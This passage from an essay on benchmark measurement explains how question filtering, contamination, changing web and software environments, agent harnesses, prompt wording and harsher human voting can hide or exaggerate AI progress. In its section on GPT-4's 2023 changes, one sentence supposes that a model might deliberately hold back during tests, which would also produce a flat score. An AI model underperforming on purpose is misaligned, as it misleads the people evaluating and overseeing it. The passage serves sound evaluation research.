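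Keeping the mix of difficulty levels constant helps only if the difficulty labels keep their meaning. If contest organizers gradually put harder problems in the easy category, a better model may score no higher in either category, and recalculating the total will not reveal the gain. The websites also set their ratings for human contestants, and a problem that people find easy may be hard for a model. Anchor items, which appear in both versions of a test, allow a statistical correction that does not depend on such labels.

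### Questions kept because models fail them

Humanity's Last Exam started with low scores because its makers had screened the questions against leading models. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a question with a definite written answer qualified only if every model, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

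Under this rule, all of these models would have scored zero on the written-answer questions if the makers had counted the screening attempts. When the makers ran the models again, the scores were low but above zero, partly because a model can answer the same question differently each time. For example, a model that solves a question half the time has a 50% chance of failing it in screening and the same chance of solving it in the later run.

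This effect can be large. Suppose a model's chances of success on the candidate questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so it would score 50% overall. If the makers keep only the questions it fails on one attempt, it will score 33% on a second attempt, because many of the remaining half are questions it usually solves but happened to miss. GPT-4o's score of 2.7% on the finished exam suggests that most of the questions left in it were beyond the model, rather than ones it had missed by bad luck.

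A low starting score is therefore weak evidence of how models compare with earlier ones or with people. Later changes in the score are more informative because the makers stopped filtering questions against new models once they published the exam. Figures from Zhu and colleagues imply an average score of about 38%, weighted toward stronger models, across 56 models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Some of those models may have used tools such as web search, so model improvement is probably not the only reason for the rise.

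Dropping the questions that every model in a group solves also lowers the scores of models outside the group. For their quiz about everyday life in Taiwan, Huang and colleagues dropped 969 of 2,665 candidate questions because all seven of their models solved them. To measure the effect on an outside model, they repeated the selection with six of the models and tested the seventh. The models tested this way scored 8 to 16 points lower on the selected questions than on the full set. Their ranking stayed the same, except that two nearly tied models swapped places.

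Qwen3.8-27B, which played no part in the selection, fell from 72% to 59%. These figures imply that it would have solved about 95% of the discarded questions. So most of its drop came from the removal of easy questions that nearly any model could answer, rather than from the selection of questions that exploited the seven models' particular weaknesses. If all questions were equally hard, it would need to improve by about 0.6 units to return to 72%. A benchmark maker who repeated the selection for every new edition could cancel out that much progress each time.

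Selecting questions that models fail also selects questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 5 of 100 candidate questions have wrong official answers, and that models solve 80 of the other 95. Removing those 80 leaves 20 questions, 5 of which have wrong official answers, so the error rate rises from 5% to 25%.

Some such errors reached Humanity's Last Exam. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 of the exam's multi-step physics questions, 16 of which had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The reviewers did not choose these questions at random, so the error rate may differ in the rest of the exam. But anything like that rate would put the ceiling on scores well below 100%. An exam assembled without the filter would probably contain fewer errors.

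### Harder questions or lost answers

A model may do worse on new questions than on old ones because the new questions are harder or because it memorized answers to the old ones. Either could hide progress when a newer model's score on the new test is compared with an older model's score on the old test. The correction is to raise the newer model's score if the new questions are harder, and to lower the older model's score if it memorized answers.

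The timing of the drop helps distinguish harder questions from memorization. Harder questions should lower every model's score at the same point, while memorization should lower each model's score at its own training cutoff and cause no drop for models that never saw the old questions.

Jain and colleagues found the second pattern on problems from LeetCode, one of the contest websites. The base version of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model solved about 60% of the problems from May 2023 but almost none of those from September, the month DeepSeek released it. GPT-4o's success rate fell on problems from November 2023 onwards, which matches its official cutoff. With only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, monthly scores are noisy, but chance alone would not explain a drop from 60% to almost zero.

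GPT-4 Turbo is a good comparison because the tested version had a training cutoff of April 2023, before the benchmark's first problem, so it could not have memorized any of them. Its scores did not change drastically from month to month. If the LeetCode problems had suddenly become much harder in September, its scores should have dropped too. The other models' drops largely disappeared on AtCoder, a second contest website, which suggests that the leak mainly involved LeetCode problems.

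Memorization can also inflate scores more on hard problems than on easy ones. *BenchChecker* (2026) tries to identify the problems in SWE-bench Verified that models had seen in training, and recalculates the scores of the ten best systems without them. On problems that would take a person one to four hours, every system's score fell by more than a fifth. On problems that would take up to an hour, the scores fell by less than a tenth. The paper attributes this to models relying more on memory when they can't solve a problem by other means. If so, replacing leaked questions with new ones of equal difficulty lowers scores more when the questions are hard.

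Finding no drop in scores at the cutoff is weaker evidence than finding one. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) checked eight models for a drop, using 1,643 multi-step questions that an OpenAI model wrote from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. If the models had been relying on memorized papers, they should have done worse on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. Instead, they did 2.2 percentage points better on average.

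The researchers then turned some of the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions by removing words from the abstracts. This time, scores usually fell after the cutoff. On one set of mathematics papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 3.5 points and the largest Llama 3.1 model lost 5.3, as judged by another language model. The drops were smaller on a second set, between 0.7 and 2.3 points.

Rewording had a similar effect on LiveCodeBench. Zhang and colleagues had a model rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same programs would still solve them. GPT-4o had done worse on original problems released after its training cutoff than on earlier ones, but it showed no clear drop on the rewritten versions. The results were less clear for questions about news events from Wikipedia, where rewriting reduced GPT-4o mini's drop only from 7.6 points to 5.0.

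A smaller experiment suggests why the form of a question matters. The researchers took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish that data. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answer to each question. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of questions that a model had written from the same papers. The model-written questions seem to have prompted much less direct recall.

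Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that a steady score across the cutoff doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of contamination. They haven't established why scores rose 2.2 points in their main experiment, but they suggest that recent papers may include more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier. If so, easier questions could have offset a loss of memorized answers, much as harder questions can offset an improvement in the models.

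### What the ImageNet replication got wrong

Even people who try hard to match the difficulty of an old test can fail. In the best-studied example, Benjamin Recht's team replicated ImageNet, and scores fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images. Researchers had been tuning models against the original test for years, so an obvious suspicion was that the models had become too closely fitted to it, a problem similar to memorization but milder.

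*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reported scores that did not fit this suspicion. The models kept their ranking, and each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. If the best models had led because they fit the old images, much of that lead should have disappeared. Recht's team concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

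This was puzzling, because the team had taken care to match the two sets. ImageNet's original makers had shown candidate pictures to paid online workers, asked them to pick out those of a given object, such as a goldfish, and kept the pictures that most workers recognized. Recht's team collected new pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing website, and measured how often workers picked each one. They did the same for a sample of the old pictures, then chose new pictures with a similar range of rates. By this measure, the new set looked slightly easier, with an average rate of 73% against 71% for the old one.

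*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found the flaw. The replication team had asked only about ten workers about each picture, so the measured rates were noisy. Most candidates from Flickr were harder to recognize than ImageNet pictures, which had already passed a quality check. A high measured rate was therefore more likely to be partly luck for a Flickr picture than for an ImageNet picture with the same rate.

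Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. Every coin in the first pile always lands heads, and the second pile contains ordinary coins. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the ordinary coins that landed heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as those in the first pile, but when someone flips them again, about half the flips come up tails.

They also worked out a simple mathematical version. Its assumed distributions of recognition rates for the two sources have shapes set by two numbers, α and β. If n workers judge each picture, the new set behaves like a mixture:

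new set = n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet-like pictures + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × ordinary Flickr pictures

With α and β both equal to 2 and ten workers per picture, 71% (10/14) of the new set has the intended distribution. The other 29% is as hard to recognize as the unfiltered candidates. Forty workers would raise the first share to 91%, but no finite number would raise it to 100%.

To measure the error, Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 new workers. The average recognition rate was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one, so the new pictures were harder to recognize after all. Rates were higher overall than in the first study because the researchers had changed how they recruited and screened workers, but both sets went through the same process. After correcting for the difference in recognition rates, they estimated that 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, of an 11.7-point drop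 remained unexplained.

So about eight of the lost points came from how the team selected the images. The first study was right that the new images were harder, but checking the rates used for selection could not have revealed why, because the two sets looked alike by those rates. Benchmark makers can make the same mistake if they screen new questions with a few trial runs and keep the ones that seem as hard as the old questions. Running new trials on the selected questions would reveal the mistake.

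### Running old models on the new questions

The most useful check is to test an older model and a newer one on the same new questions. If the questions appeared after both models were trained, neither can have memorized them. The difference between their scores then reflects progress on those questions, even if we don't know whether they are harder than the old ones.

Testing a newer model on the old questions is often easier than testing an older model on the new ones, because the newer model is still available. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* notes that each release of the benchmark has a fixed set of tasks, so scores within a release are comparable. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, part of a public collection of ready-to-run tests, lets testers choose a release by its date. But a newer model may have trained on the old questions once they were published, in which case its score will exaggerate progress.

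An older model may also do worse on the new questions than it did on the old ones. Three further tests can help to find out why:

| Test | If the new questions are harder | If the model had memorized old answers |
|---|---|---|
| Try a model whose training ended before the old questions appeared | It also does worse on the new questions | It does about equally well on both |
| Compare models with different cutoffs | All of them drop at the same date | Each drops at its own cutoff |
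| Reword the old questions | Scores on them stay high | Scores on them fall |

Both causes may apply, in which case the results will be mixed. Rewording is the least reliable of these tests because it can accidentally change a question's difficulty.

All of this depends on the older models still being available. When Zhang and colleagues retested LiveCodeBench, they had to leave out Gemini 1.5 and a DeepSeek model because the developers had already retired them. Running the older models as soon as the new questions are ready is safest. LiveBench's maintainers could measure the 1.2% drop because they had run the same models on each version of the benchmark. They test only about 50 models and 200 questions a month, and keep roughly two models from each family. After several years, even the oldest models on their list will be fairly recent, and comparisons with the first versions of the benchmark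 will have to go through a chain of overlapping versions.

Results for individual questions make these checks much easier. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU with 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, a later version designed to be harder. The newer group scored markedly higher despite the harder test. The paper argues that we can't tell from total scores alone how much of this came from better models and how much from contamination. With answers to each question, researchers could see whether the gains were concentrated on questions that had leaked. To make that possible, the paper introduces OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10 million answers from 444 models.

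## Same tasks, changed environment

A task can become harder or easier even if nobody edits its text. Many benchmarks now test agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The outcome depends on websites, software packages and computers that other people keep changing. The usual changes leave different traces in the logs:

| What changed | Effect on scores | What the logs show |
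|---|---|---|
| A website's layout, or its blocking of automated visitors | Usually down | Error pages and CAPTCHAs, with many agents failing at the same site |
| The correct answer | Down | Different agents giving the same "wrong" answer |
| Software that a task depends on | Either way | Installation errors, and a reference solution that no longer passes |
| Time or memory limits | Down if tighter, up if looser | Timeouts, and processes that stop when memory runs out |
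| The grader | Either way | A different mark for the same output |
| The program that connects the model to its tools | Either way | Malformed commands, or a different number of steps |
| The limit on how much text the model may write | Down if tighter, up if looser | Answers that break off |

Rerunning a frozen model shows the combined effect of these changes if its score moves by more than chance would explain. Chance alone can move the score considerably. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems and found that single runs of the same system differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

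### Live websites and stored copies

WebVoyager, a widely used test of web agents, has 643 tasks on 15 real websites. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues checked all of them by hand for *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) and found that more than 75 had fixed dates. One is to find a hotel in Bali for 1 to 4 January 2024, which is no longer possible. Testers usually move such dates into the future, but not all in the same way. One team added eight months, and many others don't say what they did. The new date affects how hard the task is, because on some sites an agent must click through a calendar month by month to reach a later date.

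The tester's location matters too. The sports site ESPN shows some sports on its home page only to visitors from certain countries, and visitors from the European Union often have to respond to a cookie notice first.

Akkil and colleagues wrote a revised benchmark of 535 tasks, whose dates the software sets relative to the day of the test. OpenAI's web agent Operator solved 68.6% of them, although OpenAI had reported 87% on the original. The 18-point gap doesn't measure how much the web had changed, because Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy questions, which made up about 15% of the original, and failed agents that finished a task on a different website from the one named.

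*WebFovea* (2026), which introduces an agent that works from images of web pages, gives a more direct count for 100 tasks on live sites. The agent answered about 55 correctly in at least one run. For 13 others, the official answer no longer matched the site or relied on a different definition, and for 16, the researchers couldn't reach the site from their network. If these groups don't overlap, only 71 tasks could be passed, and the agent solved about 77% of those. As more answers go out of date, an agent would have to keep improving to stay at 55.

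Testing on stored copies of web pages stops this drift but brings other problems. According to *TimeWarp* (2026), the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, makes a poor test site because agents get errors when they follow links to unsaved pages, and because the archive limits how quickly anyone can request pages. Researchers can instead build imitation websites. The 65 sites in *Back to Basics* (2026) all run on one local server, and many share a fictional city and company. Imitation sites stay the same from year to year, but they tend to have simpler layouts and fewer kinds of controls than real sites. A flat score on them may therefore be weak evidence about progress on the live web.

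In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same search-heavy tasks on the live web and on stored pages and got substantially different results. They caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a changing web, because the stored pages also changed which evidence the models could reach and how it appeared.

Even with a fixed set of documents, the search tool greatly affects scores. BrowseComp-Plus, a 2025 reworking of OpenAI's search benchmark BrowseComp, replaces the live web with about 100,000 stored documents. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with a more modern search tool.

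### The repair of Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each task comes with a stored software environment, but many agents and graders still download packages from the internet during the test. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that led to repairs in 28 tasks. In 16 of them the instructions did not match the grader, in 12 something outside the task had changed since release, and in 8 the memory, time or other resources were inadequate. Some tasks had more than one problem.

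Deciding which tasks have drifted isn't straightforward. The maintainers counted nine rather than 12 in their May release note (Terminal-Bench, 2026). The cheaper AI models that Buchanan and colleagues tried as auditors agreed poorly on this category, so the researchers relied on rerunning each task's reference solution. If a solution that used to pass now fails, something in the task's environment has changed.

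The repaired version is called Terminal-Bench 2.1. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists scores on both versions for 14 combinations of model and agent software. The changes range from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 12.1, with an average gain of 4.8. These are large enough to hide a difference between models:

| Model, run in Claude Code | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9% | 58.5% |
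| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 70.1% |

Opus scores higher than Sonnet on both versions. But someone who compared Sonnet's score on the repaired version (58.5%) with Opus's score on the old one (58.0%) might conclude that the two were equally capable.

Most of the improvement came from fairer grading. On five tasks where the grader had not matched the instructions, the pass rate rose from at most 15% to over 50%. Those five account for about 63% of all the movement in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Most such faults had been there from the start, but fixing them still means that new scores can't be compared with earlier ones.

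Drift had a much smaller effect, at least where it can be separated from other faults. Eight of the repaired tasks had drifted but had no other listed problem. Their average pass rate was 45% before the repair and 40% after it. Outdated software had therefore not been lowering these scores, even though it had broken the reference solutions. This is probably because a reference solution follows fixed steps, while an agent can look for another way when a package is missing.

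Drift had even raised the score on one of the eight tasks, which involved formatting a document. The broken environment left the grader without the correct text to compare against, so it accepted answers it should have rejected. The pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers that show whether old results are still usable. If the first number changes, testers must run the models again because the tasks or resources have changed. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the old attempts. If the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

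### Bigger computers and longer time limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six computing resource settings. In the strictest setting, the system stopped an attempt as soon as it used more than the memory recommended for the task. The model scored 6 points higher with no resource limits than in the strictest setting.

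Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended level cut the rate of infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by only another 1.6 points, yet the score rose by almost 4 points, because the extra resources were now making the tasks easier. In one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing large data-analysis packages. If memory is too limited, the attempt ends during installation, before the model has written any of its solution, while models that write the mathematics from scratch avoid the problem.

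The effect depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.5 points.

Outside services can also interfere with grading. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, mentions graders that failed because public package libraries limit how often a computer may download from them. The developers patched the affected tasks and averaged four runs of each benchmark.

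Testers also have to decide how to count such failures. Buchanan and colleagues excluded attempts that ended in infrastructure errors, about 27% of the total, from their analysis of why agents fail. If an agent succeeds in 60% of the remaining attempts, counting the excluded ones as failures would lower its score to 44%.

Time limits had a larger effect than memory in these studies. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of the failed attempts had run out of time. Buchanan and colleagues ran OpenAI's models in both Codex, OpenAI's own program, and Terminus 2, a simple one that comes with the benchmark. With the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2. When the limits were 32 times as long, that gap closed, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5.

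Most of the gap was therefore a difference in speed. Some users may well need the work done quickly, so the longer limit isn't automatically the right one. But new models often get better results by working longer, and a fixed time limit can cancel out that improvement.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives models eight hours for every task, and leading models now rarely run out of time. However, some of Claude Sonnet 5's attempts ended because it reached its maximum output length. It read or produced 21.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) in its run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

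Looser limits can also exaggerate progress. Snorkel AI lists a best score of 42.7% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, by Claude Opus 5, and 64.8% on version 4.0, by Claude Opus 5.5. Between the two versions, the maintainers reset the time and memory limits, fixed 19 tasks and removed 8. Without a score for the same model on both versions, we can't tell how much of the 22-point rise came from the newer model.

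### New models in new agent software

The program that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results is often called a harness or scaffold. Developers keep improving harnesses along with their models. *CurveShift* points out that testers almost never run recent models in old harnesses, so on agent benchmarks we usually can't separate the model's contribution from the harness's. A flat score may therefore hide a better model that ran in a harness that suits it less well.

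To see how much the software matters, Zhu and colleagues replaced the separate programs of several agent benchmarks with a single shared one, while keeping the tasks and the rules for success. The score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, rose from 36.7% to 63.3% on a set of database tasks. The original program had required commands in a text format that the model often got wrong.

On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, changing the environment reversed the ranking of two models. GPT-4o's score fell from 61.2% to 28.7%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 20.0% to 55.7%. The earlier scores are published results, not new runs, so other differences may have contributed. Shifts this large could still easily hide the improvement from one generation of models to the next.

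Other comparisons found much smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two recent models in three open-source programs on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points between programs, although tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that, on 300 live-website tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% in one browsing program, at a cost of $1,577, and 36.7% in another, at a cost of $246. Chance could explain the gap in scores, but not the difference in cost.

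### Harmless changes of wording

Test conditions also affect the scores of systems that aren't agents. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and had a language model reword them without changing the correct answers. They then tested eight fairly small open models on the originals and an average of about 20 rewordings per problem.

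In one problem, the task is to find the total thickness of four books. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave the right answer to the original, to a more polite version and to one set in an artist's studio. When a rewording split the problem into a series of smaller questions, its answer was that it didn't have enough information.

Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the original problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. It solved 99.2% of them in at least one wording but only 38.2% in every wording. Across all the models and benchmarks, the average gap between these two measures was 74.7 points.

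That figure makes scores look more fragile than they are, because one wrong answer in about 20 attempts counts against a model. A model that answered each wording correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 21 wordings right only 34% of the time, though its score on any one version of the test would still be about 95%.

The results for particular kinds of rewording are more informative. Adding blank space made 11.7% of the models' correct answers wrong, while splitting a problem into smaller questions made 48.9% wrong. Rewording also corrected some wrong answers. Rewriting problems in the style of a computer program turned 21.6% of wrong answers into correct ones, but it also turned 41.2% of correct answers into wrong ones.

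At those rates, a model that scored 90% on the original wording would score 55% on the program-style version. A chart that compared this score with an older model's 55% on the original wording would show no progress. This is an extreme example, since the rates are averages over eight models and stronger ones may lose less. The researchers also used language models to check that each rewording kept the original meaning and to mark the answers, and they haven't compared those judgments with people's. But the example shows why testers should keep the wording fixed when they compare models, or try several wordings on each model.

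### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou note that complaints about AI assistants getting "dumber" have followed almost every widely used model. Rising expectations explain some of these complaints, but companies also change the model behind a product's name. In July 2023, the three researchers published a test of whether such a change had made a model worse, comparing the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The June version appeared to be far worse.

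In one of their tests, the model had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, with instructions to think step by step. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Another test used 50 easy LeetCode problems. The share of answers that LeetCode accepted without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon replied that neither result showed a loss of capability. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero. They also tried numbers that were not prime and concluded that both versions were mostly guessing. The March version tended to guess "prime" and the June version "not prime".

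The programming score fell because the June version had started to surround its code with formatting marks that make code display neatly in a chat window. The researchers submitted the replies unedited, and the marks stopped even correct code from running.

Lingjiao Chen's team later revised the study to use equal numbers of primes and non-primes. The March version then scored 84% and the June version 51%. The original 95-point drop was therefore mostly a product of the test, but a real difference remained, since the March version could evidently do part of the task and the June version did no better than guessing. The team attributed some of the difference to the June version being less likely to work step by step when told to.

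After the team removed the extra marks, the result on the programming problems reversed. The June version solved 70% of them, and the March version still solved 52%. With only 50 problems, this is weak evidence that the model had improved at programming, but it clearly contradicts the idea that it had become much worse.

The June version didn't follow the prompt's instruction to return only code, so a company whose software relied on code-only replies would have found it worse. But a trivial edit to the replies showed that the model could still write the code. To tell changed behaviour from lost capability, testers can vary the prompt, the answer format or the time allowed and see whether the score recovers. If it does, the model still has the capability under the new conditions. If it doesn't, the capability may be gone, or the testers may not have found the right conditions. A model that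 deliberately held back during tests would also produce a flat score.

Such checks require the model's full responses as well as its scores. Narayanan and Kapoor could trace the programming result to the formatting because Lingjiao Chen's team had published the models' responses.

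## Judges, rivals and users that change with the models

OpenAI changed GPT-4 between March and June 2023, though by less than the first tests suggested. People also judge unchanged models more harshly because they get used to better ones, so their ratings can stay flat while AI improves. The same can happen to scores that depend on beating rival models or on which work users choose to hand over.

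### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues used Chatbot Arena's public voting record to test whether people's verdicts on the same models changed between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors write their own prompts, see answers from two models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence it.

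Of the 129 models in the record, the researchers kept 106 with fixed versions. These were either dated versions that companies present as unchanging or models with public weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). The researchers excluded names such as "gemini-pro", which a company can attach to a newer model at any time. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. By August 2024 the share was 17.8 points higher than in May 2023. Newer models replacing older ones can't explain the rise, because the researchers compared each pair only with itself at other dates.

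Few pairs stayed on the site for the whole period. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and a typical vote was on a pair that lasted only about two months. The 17.8 points therefore come from joining many short, overlapping records. Among pairs that voters judged for at least six months, the rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month.

New models kept arriving on the site as a whole, and their improvement roughly cancelled out the harsher voting. "Both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of the total in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although the average later model would be expected to score 78% against the average earlier one. Subtracting the estimated effect of harsher voting, 17.8 points, from 20.6% suggests that voters applying May 2023 standards would have rejected both later models only about 3% of the time. This figure is rough because the 17.8 points have a standard error of 2.7 and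 come only from pairs of unchanged models.

The cancellation was less neat than the two site-wide figures suggest. The monthly share ranged from 13.8% to a peak of 20.6% in August 2024. Traffic surged on 7 August, and the share of double rejections on unchanged pairs jumped by almost nine points. The record ends a week later, so the surge probably raised the final figure. The long-term trend depends less on the surge and is still 1.56 points a month without that week.

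The extra rejections replaced votes for one of the two answers, while the share of ties stayed the same. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time. This share fell by up to nine points in 2023, when the site had far fewer votes, but showed no trend in 2024. So at least in 2024, voters became harder to satisfy without getting worse at telling a better answer from a weaker one.

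### Stricter voters or harder questions

People may reject an unchanged model's answers more often because they expect more or notice more mistakes. The answers may also have become worse, for example because people ask harder questions.

Chen and colleagues first checked whether stricter people had replaced more lenient ones, and found that this couldn't fully explain the rise in double rejections. The record identifies voters by a code derived from their network address, which usually represents one person or household but can cover more. Among the 24,508 codes that appeared over at least a month, the share of double rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. It rose by 2.30 points a month in the rare cases where the same code judged the same pair more than a month apart.

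Newcomers grew harsher too, with their first recorded vote on a given pair 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived. They had no earlier votes on the site, at least under that code, so they may have brought higher expectations from using AI elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make people harsher in the next, which suggests that expectations rise slowly.

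None of these tests separates higher expectations from harder questions. A person may ask harder questions as models improve, and someone who arrived in 2024 may have started with harder ones than someone who arrived in 2023. Separating the two requires knowing what people asked, but the record contains no text of prompts or answers. It does contain each prompt's language and length, whether it involves code or mathematics, and seven labels for features such as complexity. A language model assigned these labels by the same criteria throughout.

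Adjusting for all this lowered the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. On easy English prompts with a single question, the trend was 1.30 points a month. This is the study's best evidence that harder questions were not the main cause.

Still, two programming questions can have the same labels even when one is much harder. Chen and colleagues used a method by the economist Emily Oster to calculate that selection on unrecorded features of prompts, such as difficulty, would have to be 36 times as strong as selection on the recorded ones to explain away the trend.

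That figure assumes that even complete information about the prompts would explain only 2.6% of the variation in votes. If so, the chance of a double rejection would differ between prompts by a standard deviation of only about 6 percentage points. This seems too small, because some questions are trivial for both models and others are beyond both. The study also tries larger values:

| Share of the variation in votes that prompts could explain | Implied standard deviation between prompts | How strong hidden selection would have to be, relative to recorded |
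|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 6 points | 36 times |
| 10% | 12 points | 2.7 times |
| 23% | 18 points | equally strong |

Harder questions could therefore account for more of the rise than the figure of 36 suggests. They could account for all of it only if the hidden features mattered a great deal and changed over time in much the same way as the recorded ones.

Votes on identical prompts would help settle this. The record marks prompts that recur often, and the rise on these was 1.61 points a month. But there were so few votes that the standard error was 0.96, and the mix of recurring prompts may have changed.

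A company can also change how it runs a fixed model, for instance by adding hidden instructions or limiting answer length. The researchers checked the answer lengths of 40 models and found only eight that were stable by their criteria. On pairs of those eight, double rejections rose by 1.16 points a month, which is slower than the overall trend but still clear. Changes in how companies ran the models may therefore explain part of the rise, though the rate could also be slower because these pairs cover different periods.

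The record ends in August 2024, before reasoning models became common. The trend can't have continued at the same pace for long, because within about four years voters would be rejecting both answers every time from an average pair of unchanged models. It would take newer votes to establish whether people are still getting stricter.

### Correcting for the drift

If votes on all models get harsher together, researchers can use votes on some models to correct the votes on others. Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 unchanged models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they used all the pairs that did not include it to estimate how much harsher votes had become in each month. They then subtracted that amount from the votes on the model's own pairs and checked whether a trend remained.

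Suppose that over half a year, double rejections rise by 11 points on pairs that include a model and by 10 points on pairs that don't. Only one point of the 11-point rise could then reflect a change in the model itself.

Before the correction, double rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month across the 18 models, and the rise was statistically significant for 17 of them. Anyone tracking only one of these models might have concluded it was getting worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

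This makes unchanged models a useful reference, but it doesn't show why the votes got harsher. Subtracting the shared trend corrects for harder questions as well as for rising expectations, if people ask the harder questions of every model. The correction works less well when a change affects some models more than others. For example, if visitors start asking more programming questions, a model that is bad at programming will still seem to have got worse.

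Saved answers would be a stricter reference. If people reject the same two answers to the same prompt more often than they used to, the change can't come from the models or the questions. Chen and colleagues suggest collecting such ratings and recommend publishing corrected and uncorrected results together. A company checking whether its customers are satisfied today needs the uncorrected figure, since rising expectations affect satisfaction.

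Standards can also become more lenient. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden found that average feedback scores on an online labour market rose sharply without a matching rise in the quality of the work, so most of the increase did not reflect real improvement.

### Why relative ratings can stay flat

Chatbot Arena's leaderboard ranks models by which of two answers people prefer, so it avoids much of the drift in "both are bad" votes. But a preference between two models measures the gap between them, which can stay the same when both improve.

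Arena ratings use the scale of the Elo system from chess. If one model leads another by D points, its expected score, counting a tie as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

This is the Rasch formula in other units, with the rival's strength in place of an item's difficulty. A lead of 174 points equals one unit of capability and gives an expected score of 73%. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or an expected score of 91%.

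Average win rates can't show general progress. Each comparison splits one point between two models, so the average score across all comparisons is 50% however good the models are.

Suppose that a company and its competitors all release new models that are 200 points stronger than their old ones:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Company's latest model, on an unchanging scale | 1100 | 1300 |
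| Average competitor, on the same scale | 1000 | 1200 |
| Expected score against an average competitor | 64% | 64% |
| Rating, if the average competitor is reset to 1000 each year | 1100 | 1100 |

The company's new model would score 76% against its old one, but the scores in the last two rows are flat. Testers have to keep some old models in the competition to see the progress. A forecaster scored against a prediction market is in a similar position, because the market's prices can also become more accurate.

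Chen and colleagues got their figure of 78% by rating all the models together over the whole period, with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 fixed at 1000. That version stayed on the site until the end, which helped connect early models with late ones. The average rating of the models in each month's comparisons rose from 823 to 1067, a gap that would give an expected score of about 80%. The 78% is a little lower because it averages the expected scores of all pairings between early and late models, and a bigger lead adds little in the most lopsided pairings.

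Harsher voting can still affect such ratings slightly, depending on how they treat rejections. These ratings treat a "both are bad" vote as a tie, which counts as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If 64% of all votes pick a winner, it leads by about 75 points. If that share falls to 50% because more people reject both answers, its lead shrinks to 58 points, even though neither model has changed. When Chen and colleagues left out ties and rejections, they got almost the same ratings, with a correlation of 0.999. This shows that the order of the models hardly depends on this choice, though the correlation would be just as high if all the gaps had shrunk in proportion.

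### Gould's missing .400 hitters

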